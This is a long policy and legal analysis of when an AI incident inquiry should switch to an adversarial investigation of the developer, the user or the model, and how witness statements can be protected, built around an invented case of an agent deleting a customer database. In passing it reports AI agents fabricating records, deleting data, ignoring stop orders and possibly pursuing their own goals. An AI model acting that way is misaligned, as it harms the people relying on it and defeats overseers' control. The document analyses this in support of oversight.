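The formula assumes that a justified switch prevents all of M, but the adversarial investigation may fail. If it succeeds with probability s, the threshold rises to F / (F + sM). Investigators who are unlikely to find out who was responsible therefore need stronger suspicion before they give up their witnesses' candour.

### Separate thresholds for developer, user and model

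The costs differ by actor, so one threshold for everybody will be wrong for somebody.

Turning adversarial needlessly can make it harder for the inquiry to learn what happened. The developer's engineers know more about the system than anyone else, and once one of them is a suspect, the others will want lawyers. But if the inquiry misses a guilty developer, that developer may go on to sell the same system to thousands of customers.

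An inquiry usually depends less on the user than on the developer, because prompts and login records show most of what the user did. An unnecessary switch to adversarial investigation therefore loses less information when the subject is the user. A malicious user can also do less damage than a malicious developer, though the user could try again with another company's agent.

A needless investigation of the model mainly takes up examiners' time and keeps the model out of use while they work, whereas a missed case could recur wherever the model runs. Since a model can't be a defendant, investigating it should mean that outside examiners take over the saved copy of the agent, rerun it, and obtain the developer's test results. If they also interviewed the developer's staff as suspects, a needless investigation of the model would be nearly as burdensome as one of the developer, and a low threshold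 would be hard to justify.

In one version of the invented case, the web page had no hidden text, so there is no outside attacker to consider. Investigators put the probability that the developer intended the deletion at 0.15, the user at 0.30 and the model at 0.20, with 0.35 for no intent at all. This assumes for now that exactly one of the four possibilities is true. A rule that requires a probability of 0.5 for one named suspect would not apply, because the most likely suspect is only at 0.30. Yet the probability that one of the three intended the deletion is 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.20, or 0.65.

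Now give each actor a separate track, meaning an investigation limited to that actor, with its own threshold. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units:

| Actor | Probability of intent | F | M | Threshold | Expected cost of opening the track | Expected cost of not opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.15 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| User | 0.30 | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 7 | 9 |
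| Model | 0.20 | 5 | 45 | 0.10 | 4 | 9 |

Investigators should open the user and model tracks but not the developer track. If the losses can be added together, this has an expected loss of 21.5, compared with 28.5 for opening no tracks and 36.5 for opening all three.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone:

| Change | New figures | Tracks to open |
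|---|---|---|
| Better protection for staff statements reduces the developer's F from 30 to 10 | Developer threshold 0.125 | All three |
| The developer withdraws the model everywhere, reducing the model's M from 45 to 15 | Model threshold 0.25 | User only |
| An investigation would succeed only half the time | Thresholds 0.46, 0.40 and 0.18 | Model only |
| A new message raises the developer's probability to 0.30, and the others shrink in proportion | User 0.247, model 0.165 | Developer and model |

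The first change suggests that protecting witnesses and pursuing wrongdoers conflict less than they seem to. If a switch doesn't expose what engineers have already said, a needless switch does less harm, so investigators can switch earlier.

The last change shows a weakness. The message is evidence against the developer and doesn't clear the user, but the user's probability still drops from 0.30 to just under the 0.25 threshold because the probabilities must add up to one. It would be silly to close an investigation over a difference of 0.003, so once investigators have opened a track, they should need a positive reason to close it.

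### When two actors share responsibility

The example assumed that only one actor could have intended the harm, but an employee of the developer might have arranged the deletion with someone at the retailer. Suppose investigators put the probability that the developer acted alone at 0.10, the user alone at 0.15, both together at 0.20, and the model at 0.20, leaving 0.35 for the possibility that no one intended the harm.

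The probability that somebody intended the deletion is still 0.65, but the probability that the developer was involved is now 0.10 + 0.20, or 0.30, which is enough to open its track. The user's is 0.35. The three actors' probabilities correctly add up to 0.85, more than 0.65, because the joint scenario counts once for each participant. Each track should use the probability that the actor was involved at all, rather than that it acted alone. Otherwise, two conspirators could each stay below the threshold because the joint scenario would count toward neither.

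A model's intent can also coexist with a lesser fault by the developer. If the model pursued its own goal and the developer had seen it do so in testing, the developer was reckless but didn't intend the deletion. An inquiry that treats serious recklessness as a reason to switch to adversarial investigation should include this possibility when estimating the probability that the developer's conduct justifies the switch.

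Nobody can estimate these probabilities to two decimal places, and an investigator who wants a particular result can probably adjust the figures to produce it. To limit these problems, people with no stake in the incident can set the loss ratios beforehand, when they don't know who the suspect will be. Investigators can also give ranges instead of single figures. If they think the user's probability is between 0.20 and 0.40, and no part of the range seems likelier than another, they can use the middle, because expected losses change in proportion to p. Even rough estimates would show that the 0.5 rule fails in the example.

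### Four designs

The formula says how much suspicion justifies a switch, but the trigger also needs a form that people can apply. There are four main options, and they fail in different ways:

| Design | False alarms | Missed cases | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent trigger for one named suspect | Few | Most cases where attribution fails | Make another explanation plausible |
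| Conduct trigger | Sloppy reports, automatic log deletion, unclear stop orders | Deliberate harm followed by honest reporting | Keep few logs, or tamper with someone else's |
| Separate track for each actor | More, since several tracks can open | Fewer, if the estimates are fair | Shift suspicion from one actor to another |
| Deadline, then an outside decider | Some ordinary accidents take up the decider's time | Few, but the decision comes late | Delay until evidence disappears |

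An intent trigger works well when the evidence is direct, such as a message from the engineer announcing the deletion beforehand. It also works when investigators know what certain behaviour usually means, as tax auditors do when they look for "firm indications" of fraud. It works badly when nobody can identify the person behind an agent, as in the Matplotlib attack, which AI Investigations marks "attribution blocked".

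### Conduct triggers and their error rates

To avoid the ambiguity of SB 53's clause on deceptive models, a conduct trigger should list specific acts, such as altering logs, filing a false report, withholding data or ignoring a stop order.

The trigger's accuracy depends on how often innocent people do the things on its list. Suppose that a developer intended the harm in 10 of 100 incidents, and that its staff altered logs or did something else on the list in 5 of those 10. Suppose panic or carelessness led to the same conduct in 5% of the 90 innocent incidents. The trigger would then apply in 5 deliberate cases and, on average, 4.5 innocent ones, so the probability of intent when it applies would be 5 / 9.5, or about 0.53. This is well above the developer's threshold of 0.30.

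If the wording is looser, so that 20% of innocent incidents qualify, the probability that a qualifying incident was deliberate falls to 5 / 23, or about 0.22, which is too low to justify an adversarial investigation. A trigger that covers "any missing log" might therefore cause many needless investigations at companies whose systems delete old logs automatically. Both versions miss half of the deliberate cases, because a saboteur who reports everything accurately never sets off the trigger, so conduct triggers need to be used alongside another kind of trigger.

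A trigger based on altered logs gives companies an incentive to keep poor records, since they can't alter a log they never made. GovAI recommends a duty to preserve specified data, which would reduce this incentive. An attacker who breaks into a developer's systems could also tamper with the logs to cast suspicion on the developer's staff. So when logs have been altered, investigators should find out who altered them, and shouldn't treat the alteration as a finding against the company that held them.

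### Cruise's false report

The best real example of a conduct trigger comes from a car crash. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet.

The cause of the dragging was technical. According to Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. None of this suggests that anyone wanted to hurt the pedestrian, so an inquiry that would turn adversarial only on evidence of intent behind the crash itself would have had no reason to do so.

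But Cruise also had to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day report of October 3 and its ten-day report of October 11. The first report to mention it was an update on November 3, a month after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

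Cruise had not entirely hidden the dragging from NHTSA. Employees tried to show the agency footage of the crash at a video meeting on the morning of October 3, but technical problems kept the dragging portion from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The employees didn't describe the dragging aloud, but NHTSA received a copy of the full video that same day.

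It was hard to determine whether anyone at Cruise meant to mislead the regulator. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings of October 3, but concluded that the evidence so far "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, and thought Cruise had expected regulators to understand what had happened from the video alone.

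Prosecutors took a harsher view of the written report and charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. Cruise had already agreed in September to a $1.5 million civil penalty.

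The two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because Quinn Emanuel focused on the briefings and the charge concerned the report. Cruise was also paying the firm. Still, an inquiry that had to establish intent before becoming adversarial might have accepted the firm's conclusion and stopped. A trigger based on conduct would have required only the video, the written report and evidence that staff knew about the dragging. Investigators could have had the video and the report within a day of the crash.

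The criminal charge depended on intent about the report. Prosecutors could investigate that intent after opening a case, and they didn't need a theory of why the car moved. Work on the car could also continue separately, and the civil settlement expressly left NHTSA's open investigation of the driving system unaffected.

When Cruise reviewed its other crash reports, it found four that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. A trigger for any incomplete report would have applied to all four. A better trigger would require that the missing fact is material and that the company knew it when it filed. Knowledge is also a state of mind, but internal messages can often prove it, while they may never show why the company left the fact out.

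An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose the developer of the retailer's agent reports the loss of the live database but leaves out the deletion of the backups, which its engineers were already discussing. That omission would justify investigating the report, whatever made the agent delete the data.

### The developer who blames the model

Separate tracks catch more than an intent trigger does, but suspects can try to shift suspicion from one track to another. The model is the easiest actor to blame because it has no legal representation and may produce a plausible confession if asked.

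Suppose the evidence puts the developer's probability of intent at 0.35, above its threshold of 0.30. The developer argues that the agent had formed a goal of its own, and persuades investigators to move 0.10 of that probability to the model. This lowers the developer's probability to 0.25, so the developer's track stays closed. Investigators examine the model and the developer retrains it, but nobody investigates the manager who approved the change to its training data.

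California has restricted a similar argument in civil lawsuits. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with this defence, but it cites one that tried. After its chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

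The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Such evidence can be important in deciding, for instance, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The bill's text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, explicitly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

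An inquiry should make the same distinction. Investigators need to hear if the model behaved strangely, and the developer will often be the first to know. But the law covers only civil defences and wouldn't stop a developer from steering a safety inquiry towards blaming the model, so the inquiry needs its own rules. The developer's account shouldn't lower the estimated probability that the developer is responsible unless independent evidence supports that account, and a finding about the model shouldn't end the investigation of the developer.

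Opening the model track should also require the developer to hand over its test results. An honest developer loses little by this, but one that knew about the behaviour takes a risk if it blames the model, because the records that would support its claim would also show that it released the agent anyway.

### A deadline and an outside decider

Some inquiries will never reach any threshold or find any listed conduct, and will remain unresolved. The people running them may also prefer not to decide, especially if the most likely suspect is their employer. Setting a deadline after which the matter passes to someone else prevents this.

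*Independent Counsel Provisions* (Maskell, 1998) describes a similar rule that the United States used for crimes by senior officials. When the Attorney General received an allegation against, say, a cabinet member, she had 30 days to decide whether it was specific and came from a credible source. If it met both tests, or if she made no decision in time, she had to begin a preliminary investigation of up to 90 days, with one possible extension of 60. If she then found reasonable grounds to investigate further, or if the 90 days ran out without a decision, she had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint an independent prosecutor.

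The law was designed for a conflict of interest much like the one a developer faces when it investigates itself. On paper, an Attorney General couldn't protect a colleague by doing nothing, because inaction had the same result as a finding against the colleague.

The statute also had a rule for unclear intent, which an AI protocol could borrow almost unchanged. At the first stage, the Attorney General couldn't dismiss an allegation on the ground that the official lacked a guilty state of mind. At the second, she could do so only with "clear and convincing evidence that the person lacked such state of mind" (Justia's *2012 US Code*, 2012). Congress expected this to be rare. During the preliminary investigation the Attorney General couldn't issue subpoenas, convene a grand jury or grant immunity, so she had few ways to find out what anyone had been thinking.

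A safety inquiry without legal powers is in the same position. If it can't compel anyone to hand over private messages, it shouldn't clear a suspect for lack of evidence of intent in those messages.

The precedent has two weaknesses. Appeals courts held that members of the public couldn't sue to make the Attorney General start a preliminary investigation, so the duty to start one depended partly on the Attorney General's willingness to follow it. An AI protocol could instead automatically send the file to the outside decider on a fixed date unless a written decision exists. The second weakness is that the independent prosecutors had no fixed term. Congress let the law lapse in 1999, after some very long and bitterly disputed investigations. An outside decider should therefore have a deadline too.

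Referring a case to the decider doesn't automatically start an adversarial investigation. The decider can conclude that an unexplained incident was probably an accident, so a false alarm does little harm. Delay is the greater danger, because a cloud provider may delete logs after thirty days. A ninety-day deadline is therefore useful only if somebody preserved the evidence at the start.

### Testing criteria on real incidents

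Whoever writes a trigger should test it on past incidents before relying on it. Gomez, Ball and colleagues did this in April 2026 in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, but their criteria were for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, not when investigators should start looking for a wrongdoer. A flaw in a widely used model might need international coordination even if there is no wrongdoer to look for, and sabotage in one office might need only an adversarial investigation.

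One flowchart for deciding whether to escalate an incident uses eight criteria, chosen from an initial 27. They include whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm is, whether the harm is spreading across borders, and whether anyone can reverse it. The result is escalation, an alert or no action. The flowchart was applied to ten documented incidents, and to variants with a fact changed, such as the number of countries affected.

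Five of the ten incidents escalated, including a state-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok. Two, including the Matplotlib attack, led to alerts. Three led to no action, among them an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody knew whether AI had played a part.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a traceable role, and worked poorly for harm that accumulates. Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak, but the incident didn't reach the "severe" level in any one category of harm and escalated only because the harm crossed borders. Near misses were also difficult because the severity scale measured harm that had already happened. The incident with the highest estimated severity, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, led to no action because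 military systems were out of scope. The exercise raised the question of whether such cases should be referred to another body.

Gomez and colleagues considered making intent a criterion but left it out. They thought it unnecessary for their decision and rarely possible to determine in the first assessment of an incident. They point out that the International Health Regulations apply to an outbreak whether natural or deliberate. Intent is the main reason to have an adversarial investigation at all, so their first reason doesn't apply to the switch from safety review. The difficulty of determining intent early does apply, and it favours triggers based on conduct in the first days of an inquiry.

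Three of their other findings also apply here. Rules that require confirmed harm take effect too late when the developer can see the danger but not its consequences, and a rule that requires confirmed intent would have the same fault. Rules applied to each incident separately miss patterns. One agent that ignores a stop order may have malfunctioned, but twenty agents from the same developer doing so in a week need a better explanation. Finally, legal phrases such as "infringement of obligations" are hard to apply under time pressure, as is the word "deliberately", so drafters should agree on measurable substitutes beforehand.

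The evidence for this is modest. Ten incidents can't represent every kind of risk, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. Most of the ten also have no agreed right answer, so the exercise shows where the criteria were hard to apply but not how often they were wrong.

Testing the switch in a similar way on incidents already described gives mixed results. An intent trigger with a threshold of 0.5 would probably have missed all of them at first. A conduct trigger would have applied to Cruise's report, to Replit's agent, which fabricated records, and to the agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox and ignored commands to stop. The last of these would be a false alarm if the software had merely lost its instructions, though a minor one if the only result was an outside examination of the model. The Matplotlib attack involved none of the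 listed conduct, as far as anyone knows, so only the model track or the deadline would have kept that case open.

### Model wording

No single design handles all of these incidents, so the wording below combines conduct triggers, separate tracks and a deadline. The wording is this reference's own and doesn't come from any statute or published protocol. The rule on ruling out intent and the 90-day limit follow the independent counsel law, and the rule on reports is based on the Cruise case. The other time limits are guesses that a drafter should adjust. "The lead" is the person running the safety inquiry. "The outside decider" is a person or panel chosen before any incident, with no ties to the developer or the user.

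1. When the inquiry opens, the lead must preserve the model version, logs, settings and access records. This duty doesn't depend on any suspicion.
2. The lead must notify the outside decider within 24 hours of finding reasonable grounds to believe that any person, organisation or AI system has done one of the following:
   - altered, deleted or fabricated a record of the incident, or failed to keep a record that the rules require
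   - given the inquiry or a public authority a report that misstates or omits a material fact, knowing that fact at the time
   - withheld data for more than five working days after a written request
   - continued an action after receiving a stop order that it could verify
3. Clause 2 applies whatever the purpose of the act and whatever caused the original harm. The lead must consider similar acts in related incidents together.
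4. If the evidence indicates that a person or organisation did the act, the outside decider must open an adversarial investigation into that act. If it points to an AI system, or doesn't show who was responsible, the outside decider must open the model track and decide within seven days whether to open any others.
5. The lead must estimate, as a range and with written reasons, the probability that each actor intended the harm, alone or with others. The lead must open a track for every actor whose estimate reaches the threshold set for that kind of actor before the incident. If the actor employs or pays the lead, the outside decider makes the estimate and the decision.
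6. An actor's own account can't lower its estimate without independent support. A finding that the model acted on its own doesn't close a track on the developer or the user. Once the model track opens, the developer must give the examiners all test results that show similar behaviour.
7. If the lead hasn't resolved which actor, if any, intended the harm within 90 days of the inquiry's opening, the file passes automatically to the outside decider, who must decide within 30 days whether to open any further track.
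8. Until an adversarial investigation has examined an actor, nobody may rule that actor out for lack of intent without clear and convincing evidence that the intent was absent.

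## Protecting statements made before the switch

Witnesses can learn from a trigger when an inquiry may turn adversarial, but not what will then happen to statements they have already made. In the invented case of the deleted customer database, the engineer who issued the access key will want to know this before she answers questions.

A private AI company in the United States can truthfully promise an employee little more than that it will not discipline her for what she says and will keep her account within the safety team unless the law requires disclosure. Some public inquiries can promise more because a statute or court ruling backs their promises.

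### Four protections

Suppose the engineer tells the safety inquiry: "My manager told me to skip the access review, and I objected in a message to him. In March I had seen the agent delete files in a test. I issued the key anyway." The first sentence is evidence against the manager, and the other two suggest that the engineer was reckless.

Four kinds of protection could apply to her statement:

- Confidentiality: the inquiry doesn't show the statement to outsiders.
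- Inadmissibility: a court doesn't accept the statement as evidence, though prosecutors may still read it and follow its leads.
- Immunity from use: prosecutors can't use her words against her at any stage of a criminal case, including the decision to charge her.
- Immunity from derivative use: prosecutors also can't use evidence against her that they found with the help of her words.

The table shows how each would affect four possible uses of the statement. The last row assumes that she also has immunity from use, since American law normally grants the two together.

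| Protection | The company shows her words to the retailer | A prosecutor quotes them at her trial | A prosecutor uses them to find the March test log and charges her | A prosecutor uses them to find the message and charges the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Stops it | Stops it only if no court orders disclosure | Same | Same |
| Inadmissibility | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
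| Immunity from use | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Immunity from derivative use | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |

Immunity covers only the person who receives it, so the engineer's statement could still help convict her manager. This makes it easier to keep promises to a witness while pursuing the person she accuses. Confidentiality is cruder because it keeps the statement from investigators no matter who the suspect is.

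None of the four stops the retailer from suing her if it has evidence from elsewhere. An employer can separately promise not to dismiss her.

### When the state compels an answer

American law gives its strongest protection to statements that the government forces out of people. In 1961, New Jersey's highest court ordered an investigation of traffic-ticket fixing in two boroughs. Investigators told police officers that prosecutors could use their answers against them, that the officers could refuse to incriminate themselves, and that they could lose their jobs for refusing. The officers answered, and prosecutors used some of the answers to convict them.

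In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions because people forced to choose between incriminating themselves and losing their jobs aren't choosing freely. Justice Harlan, dissenting, noted that the interviews had been civil and that Chief Garrity himself had arranged for the room in the local firehouse. The ruling therefore applies even when the coercion is polite, but not when someone volunteers a confession because he wants to tell everything.

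A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for New York sanitation workers who had lost their jobs for refusing to give up this protection. It distinguished them from employees who merely refuse to account for their work. A public employer can therefore fire employees who refuse to account for their work, as long as prosecutors can't use the answers against them.

*Garrity* restrains the state, so it rarely helps people who work for private AI companies. If the developer tells the engineer to talk or lose her job, prosecutors can usually use what she says. That may change if the government directs the company's interviews. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank's lawyers, so a trader's interviews counted as compelled by the state. The trader still lost his motion,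 because prosecutors hadn't used the interviews against him.

The government can also compel testimony by granting immunity first. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses refused to answer a grand jury's questions despite an immunity order, and a judge held them in contempt. They argued that the government owed them transactional immunity, which bars any prosecution for the offence they would have to discuss. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that immunity from the use of their testimony, and of evidence derived from it, was enough because it left them in substantially the same position as if they had stayed silent.

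The engineer's immunity would have had to cover evidence derived from her testimony as well as the testimony itself. In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), the statute kept a witness's testimony out of court but let prosecutors use it to find other evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could refuse to answer. The modern federal statute covers information "directly or indirectly derived" from the testimony. In 2000, the Court confirmed that the constitutional privilege covers compelled testimony that may lead to incriminating evidence, even if the testimony itself is harmless. If the engineer had testified under such an order, her mention of the March test would therefore have been protected.

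A prosecutor who later charges an immunised witness must prove that the evidence came from a source wholly independent of the witness's testimony. The witnesses in *Kastigar* objected that nobody could trace all the subtle ways testimony helps an investigator. The court thought putting the burden of proof on the prosecution answered this objection. That seems optimistic. A prosecutor who has read a statement may not know which of his later ideas came from it, so it is safer if he never reads it.

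The immunity applies only in criminal cases, and it doesn't cover perjury or false statements. Federal prosecutors can seek an immunity order from a court, and some federal agencies can issue one with the Attorney General's approval, but a safety team can't grant immunity.

### Company lawyers and their warning

Companies often have lawyers investigate serious trouble because a client's confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice are privileged, which means a court normally won't force either of them to disclose what they said. The leading case on employee interviews is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

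In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made payments to foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent its foreign managers a questionnaire, and he and outside lawyers interviewed those managers and about 33 other people. The tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited attorney-client privilege to senior people who act on legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because employees further down the company often have the relevant facts, and it upheld Upjohn's claim.

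The privilege covered what employees had told the lawyers but not the underlying facts. The tax authorities could question the same employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. In the invented case, the engineer's conversation with a company lawyer might be privileged, but mentioning her message to the manager in that conversation wouldn't make the message privileged.

Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company. The ABA WCCC Working Group's *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), guidance from the American Bar Association's white-collar crime committee, recommends that lawyers explain this before an interview starts. In the suggested warning, the lawyer says she represents only the company, and that the company alone may waive the privilege and disclose the conversation to government agencies without notifying the employee.

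After an internal investigation, the internet company America Online waived its attorney-client privilege and agreed to give prosecutors its lawyers' notes of interviews with employees. Three of those employees, by then facing criminal charges, tried to stop the disclosure. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, although it described the warnings they had received as "watered down". Companies have a reason to waive the privilege, because cooperating with prosecutors can reduce their own punishment.

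A privileged interview therefore protects the engineer's employer, which may later find it useful to blame her. According to the ABA WCCC Working Group, the warning rarely makes employees refuse to answer, since being fired for not cooperating seems the more immediate risk. But an employee who answers to keep her job may not be candid, and a safety inquiry needs candid answers.

### Breach reports that courts refused to protect

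Even the company may lose the protection if it would have written the same report for business reasons. Several US courts have ruled this way about data breach investigations.

After a 2019 hack exposed data on about 100 million people, lawyers for the bank Capital One arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. Capital One had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work before the breach, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court concluded that Mandiant would have produced much the same report without any lawsuit.

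The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in Washington in 2021. It claimed to have run two investigations of a hack, one for ordinary business and one for legal advice, but the judge found little evidence of a separate business investigation. The firm had also shared the report it claimed was privileged with its IT staff and the FBI. The retailer Target had kept a separate team working on the ordinary investigation of its breach, and in 2015 a Minnesota court mostly upheld privilege for its lawyers' investigation.

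These were civil cases, but they suggest that putting a lawyer in charge may not protect a safety inquiry. Finding causes and preventing a repeat is a business purpose, and marking the report "privileged" won't change that. An AI developer should write a safety report that it expects outsiders to read, relying as far as possible on logs and tests. Its lawyers can give legal advice separately. Mixing the two would risk losing the privilege and could delay the engineers who need the findings.

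### What military and health inquiries can promise

The US Air Force can promise its witnesses more, because courts have recognised a privilege for its safety investigations. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a man injured in a bomber crash wanted the Air Force's safety report for his lawsuit against a manufacturer. The federal appeals court in Washington let the Air Force withhold its internal deliberations and what witnesses had said under a promise of confidentiality. It didn't extend the privilege to the factual findings of mechanics who had examined the wreckage.

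*United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) arose after an injured pilot sued companies over his ejection equipment. The companies requested confidential witness statements under freedom of information law. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could withhold them, reasoning that otherwise anyone could use an information request to get around a privilege that applied in court. Both rulings arose from civil claims, so they don't establish whether the privilege would protect the statements from a prosecutor.

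The crime exception in the US patient safety act lets a judge release protected evidence of a crime only if it isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The act doesn't protect a patient's original medical records.

If an AI law copied this exception, the prosecutor in the invented case could get the engineer's message from the company's servers without needing her statement. But if nobody had kept the March test log, her account might be the only evidence of the test, and a judge could release it if it was also evidence of a crime. Keeping good logs would therefore help investigators and also make a judge less likely to release the witness's statement.

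England's health safety investigators offer witnesses what they call a "safe space". Under the Health and Care Act 2022, the High Court can order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh two harms: deterring people from giving information to investigators, and making it harder to improve the safety of care. Although witnesses can't predict how a judge will weigh these, they know that a manager or police officer can't make the decision alone.

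### The Shoreham ruling

Aviation uses a similar balancing test. Under the editions of ICAO's Annex 13 in force at the time of the case below, a state could release witness statements and certain other records for purposes other than safety only if its justice authorities decided that disclosure outweighed the harm it could do to that inquiry and future ones. The EU regulation has much the same test and permits the release of only the data strictly necessary.

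The High Court applied the British version in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016). On August 22, 2015, a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham air show in West Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot survived, and police were investigating him while the Air Accidents Investigation Branch ran its own inquiry. The police asked for some of the branch's material, apparently the first such application in England and Wales.

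The court refused to release the pilot's statements, and thought it "almost inconceivable" that such statements could ever pass the test. It reasoned that disclosure would discourage people from speaking candidly after future accidents. It also thought disclosure would be unfair, because accident investigators can compel answers and had no clear practice of cautioning the people they interviewed, whereas police must caution a suspect. The police could interview the pilot themselves, and apparently had done so.

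The court did release film from cameras inside the cockpit, a contemporaneous record with significant potential value to the police. The pilots' union argued that releasing it would deter pilots from carrying cameras. The court disagreed, because these cameras were carried voluntarily, for leisure and commercial reasons that pilots would still have after the release.

The police also wanted reports on test flights and the aircraft's mechanical condition. The court refused these too, for reasons it kept confidential. The police had already dropped their request for speed calculations, and the court remarked that they could investigate such matters themselves.

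Police could use the film only for their criminal investigation, and could share it only with experts, prosecutors, and the pilot or any other defendant and their lawyers. They had to return it once any criminal proceedings ended.

An AI inquiry could sort its evidence in the same way. The agent's logs resemble the film because they recorded events as they happened, nobody made them in reliance on a promise, and a developer has its own reasons to keep them. The engineer's interview resembles the pilot's statements, but her old messages to the manager belong with the logs because she wrote them before any inquiry existed. If investigators have the agent's saved state, they can often repeat a rerun themselves, so they need the safety team's analysis less.

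Courts don't always accept that disclosure makes witnesses less candid. The High Court called the deterrent effect on witnesses "obvious" without citing any measurement of it. But in a 2010 civil case in Ontario, an appeals court upheld the release of a cockpit voice recording, noting that the trial judge had received no evidence of a chilling effect. An AI company that wants to resist disclosure should therefore be ready with evidence, for example that engineers stopped reporting problems after a previous leak.

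### What a private company can offer

Neither an AI company nor an outside evaluator such as METR can grant immunity, because only the state can limit its own power to prosecute. A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it. The prosecutor and the retailer haven't signed, so the agreement won't be a defence if either of them obtains a subpoena.

The developer can still use a contract to give the engineer substantial protection inside the company. It can bind itself, its managers and any investigators it hires not to use her statement, or leads from it, against her in a disciplinary case. This gives her something close to immunity from derivative use in the company's own proceedings. The developer can also agree to keep interview notes away from her managers, pay for her to consult an independent lawyer and, if the law allows, tell her before it discloses anything.

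AI companies already use contracts to limit what recipients do with safety information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about serious risks. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says recipients may use the information only for defined purposes, such as incident response and safety research. The forum says information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or legal liability. But the agreement governs only its members' conduct and doesn't bind a court deciding whether to order disclosure.

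A regulator's safe harbour can offer more protection than a contract because it limits what a public authority does. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, lists liability safe harbours among the measures that need regulation. Developers could adopt anonymised reporting without regulation. They could also make upfront payments that are gradually refunded if they take part in good faith. A similar deposit could support promises to witnesses if the developer forfeited money whenever it disciplined someone over a protected statement.

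Piloting safe harbours, as GovAI proposes, would be a useful start, but each safe harbour needs to specify whom it binds. A promise from one agency doesn't necessarily bind another agency, a state attorney general or a private claimant. An engineer also needs to know whether the safe harbour covers her or only her employer.

| Source of protection | What it can give the engineer | What it can't do |
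|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | No discipline based on her statement or its leads | Bind prosecutors, regulators or the retailer |
| Company's legal privilege | Confidentiality for as long as the company wants it | Stop the company from waiving it |
| Regulator's safe harbour | Relief from that regulator's penalties, if it covers individuals | Bind other authorities without a law that says so |
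| Federal immunity order | Immunity from use and derivative use in criminal cases | Stop a civil lawsuit |

### Confessing early to spoil the evidence

Critics could object that these protections help wrongdoers. Suppose the manager wanted the retailer's data deleted and had switched off a safeguard so that it would be. On the third day, he asks for an interview, confesses everything, and says where to find each incriminating file. He then claims that the whole case against him comes from a protected statement.

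Confessing to something doesn't stop investigators from proving it with other evidence. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that "a party cannot conceal a fact merely by revealing it to his lawyer". In *Kastigar*, the Court said that immunity granted "neither pardon nor amnesty", since prosecutors could still use evidence from independent sources. If the manager's protection is only a contract with his employer, it doesn't restrict prosecutors at all, and confessing to shield himself can work only in the company's disciplinary case.

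The objection is stronger when a statute protects against derivative use. If the manager mentions evidence that investigators would have found a week later, they may struggle to prove that they would have found it without him. The best defence is to preserve evidence before interviewing anyone. If the inquiry saved the settings log on the first day, the manager's confession on the third can't have led investigators to it. A dated list of planned searches would help show that they would have found emails they hadn't yet read. They might be unable to use a message on his personal phone that nobody else knew about, but they might never have found it without the confession.

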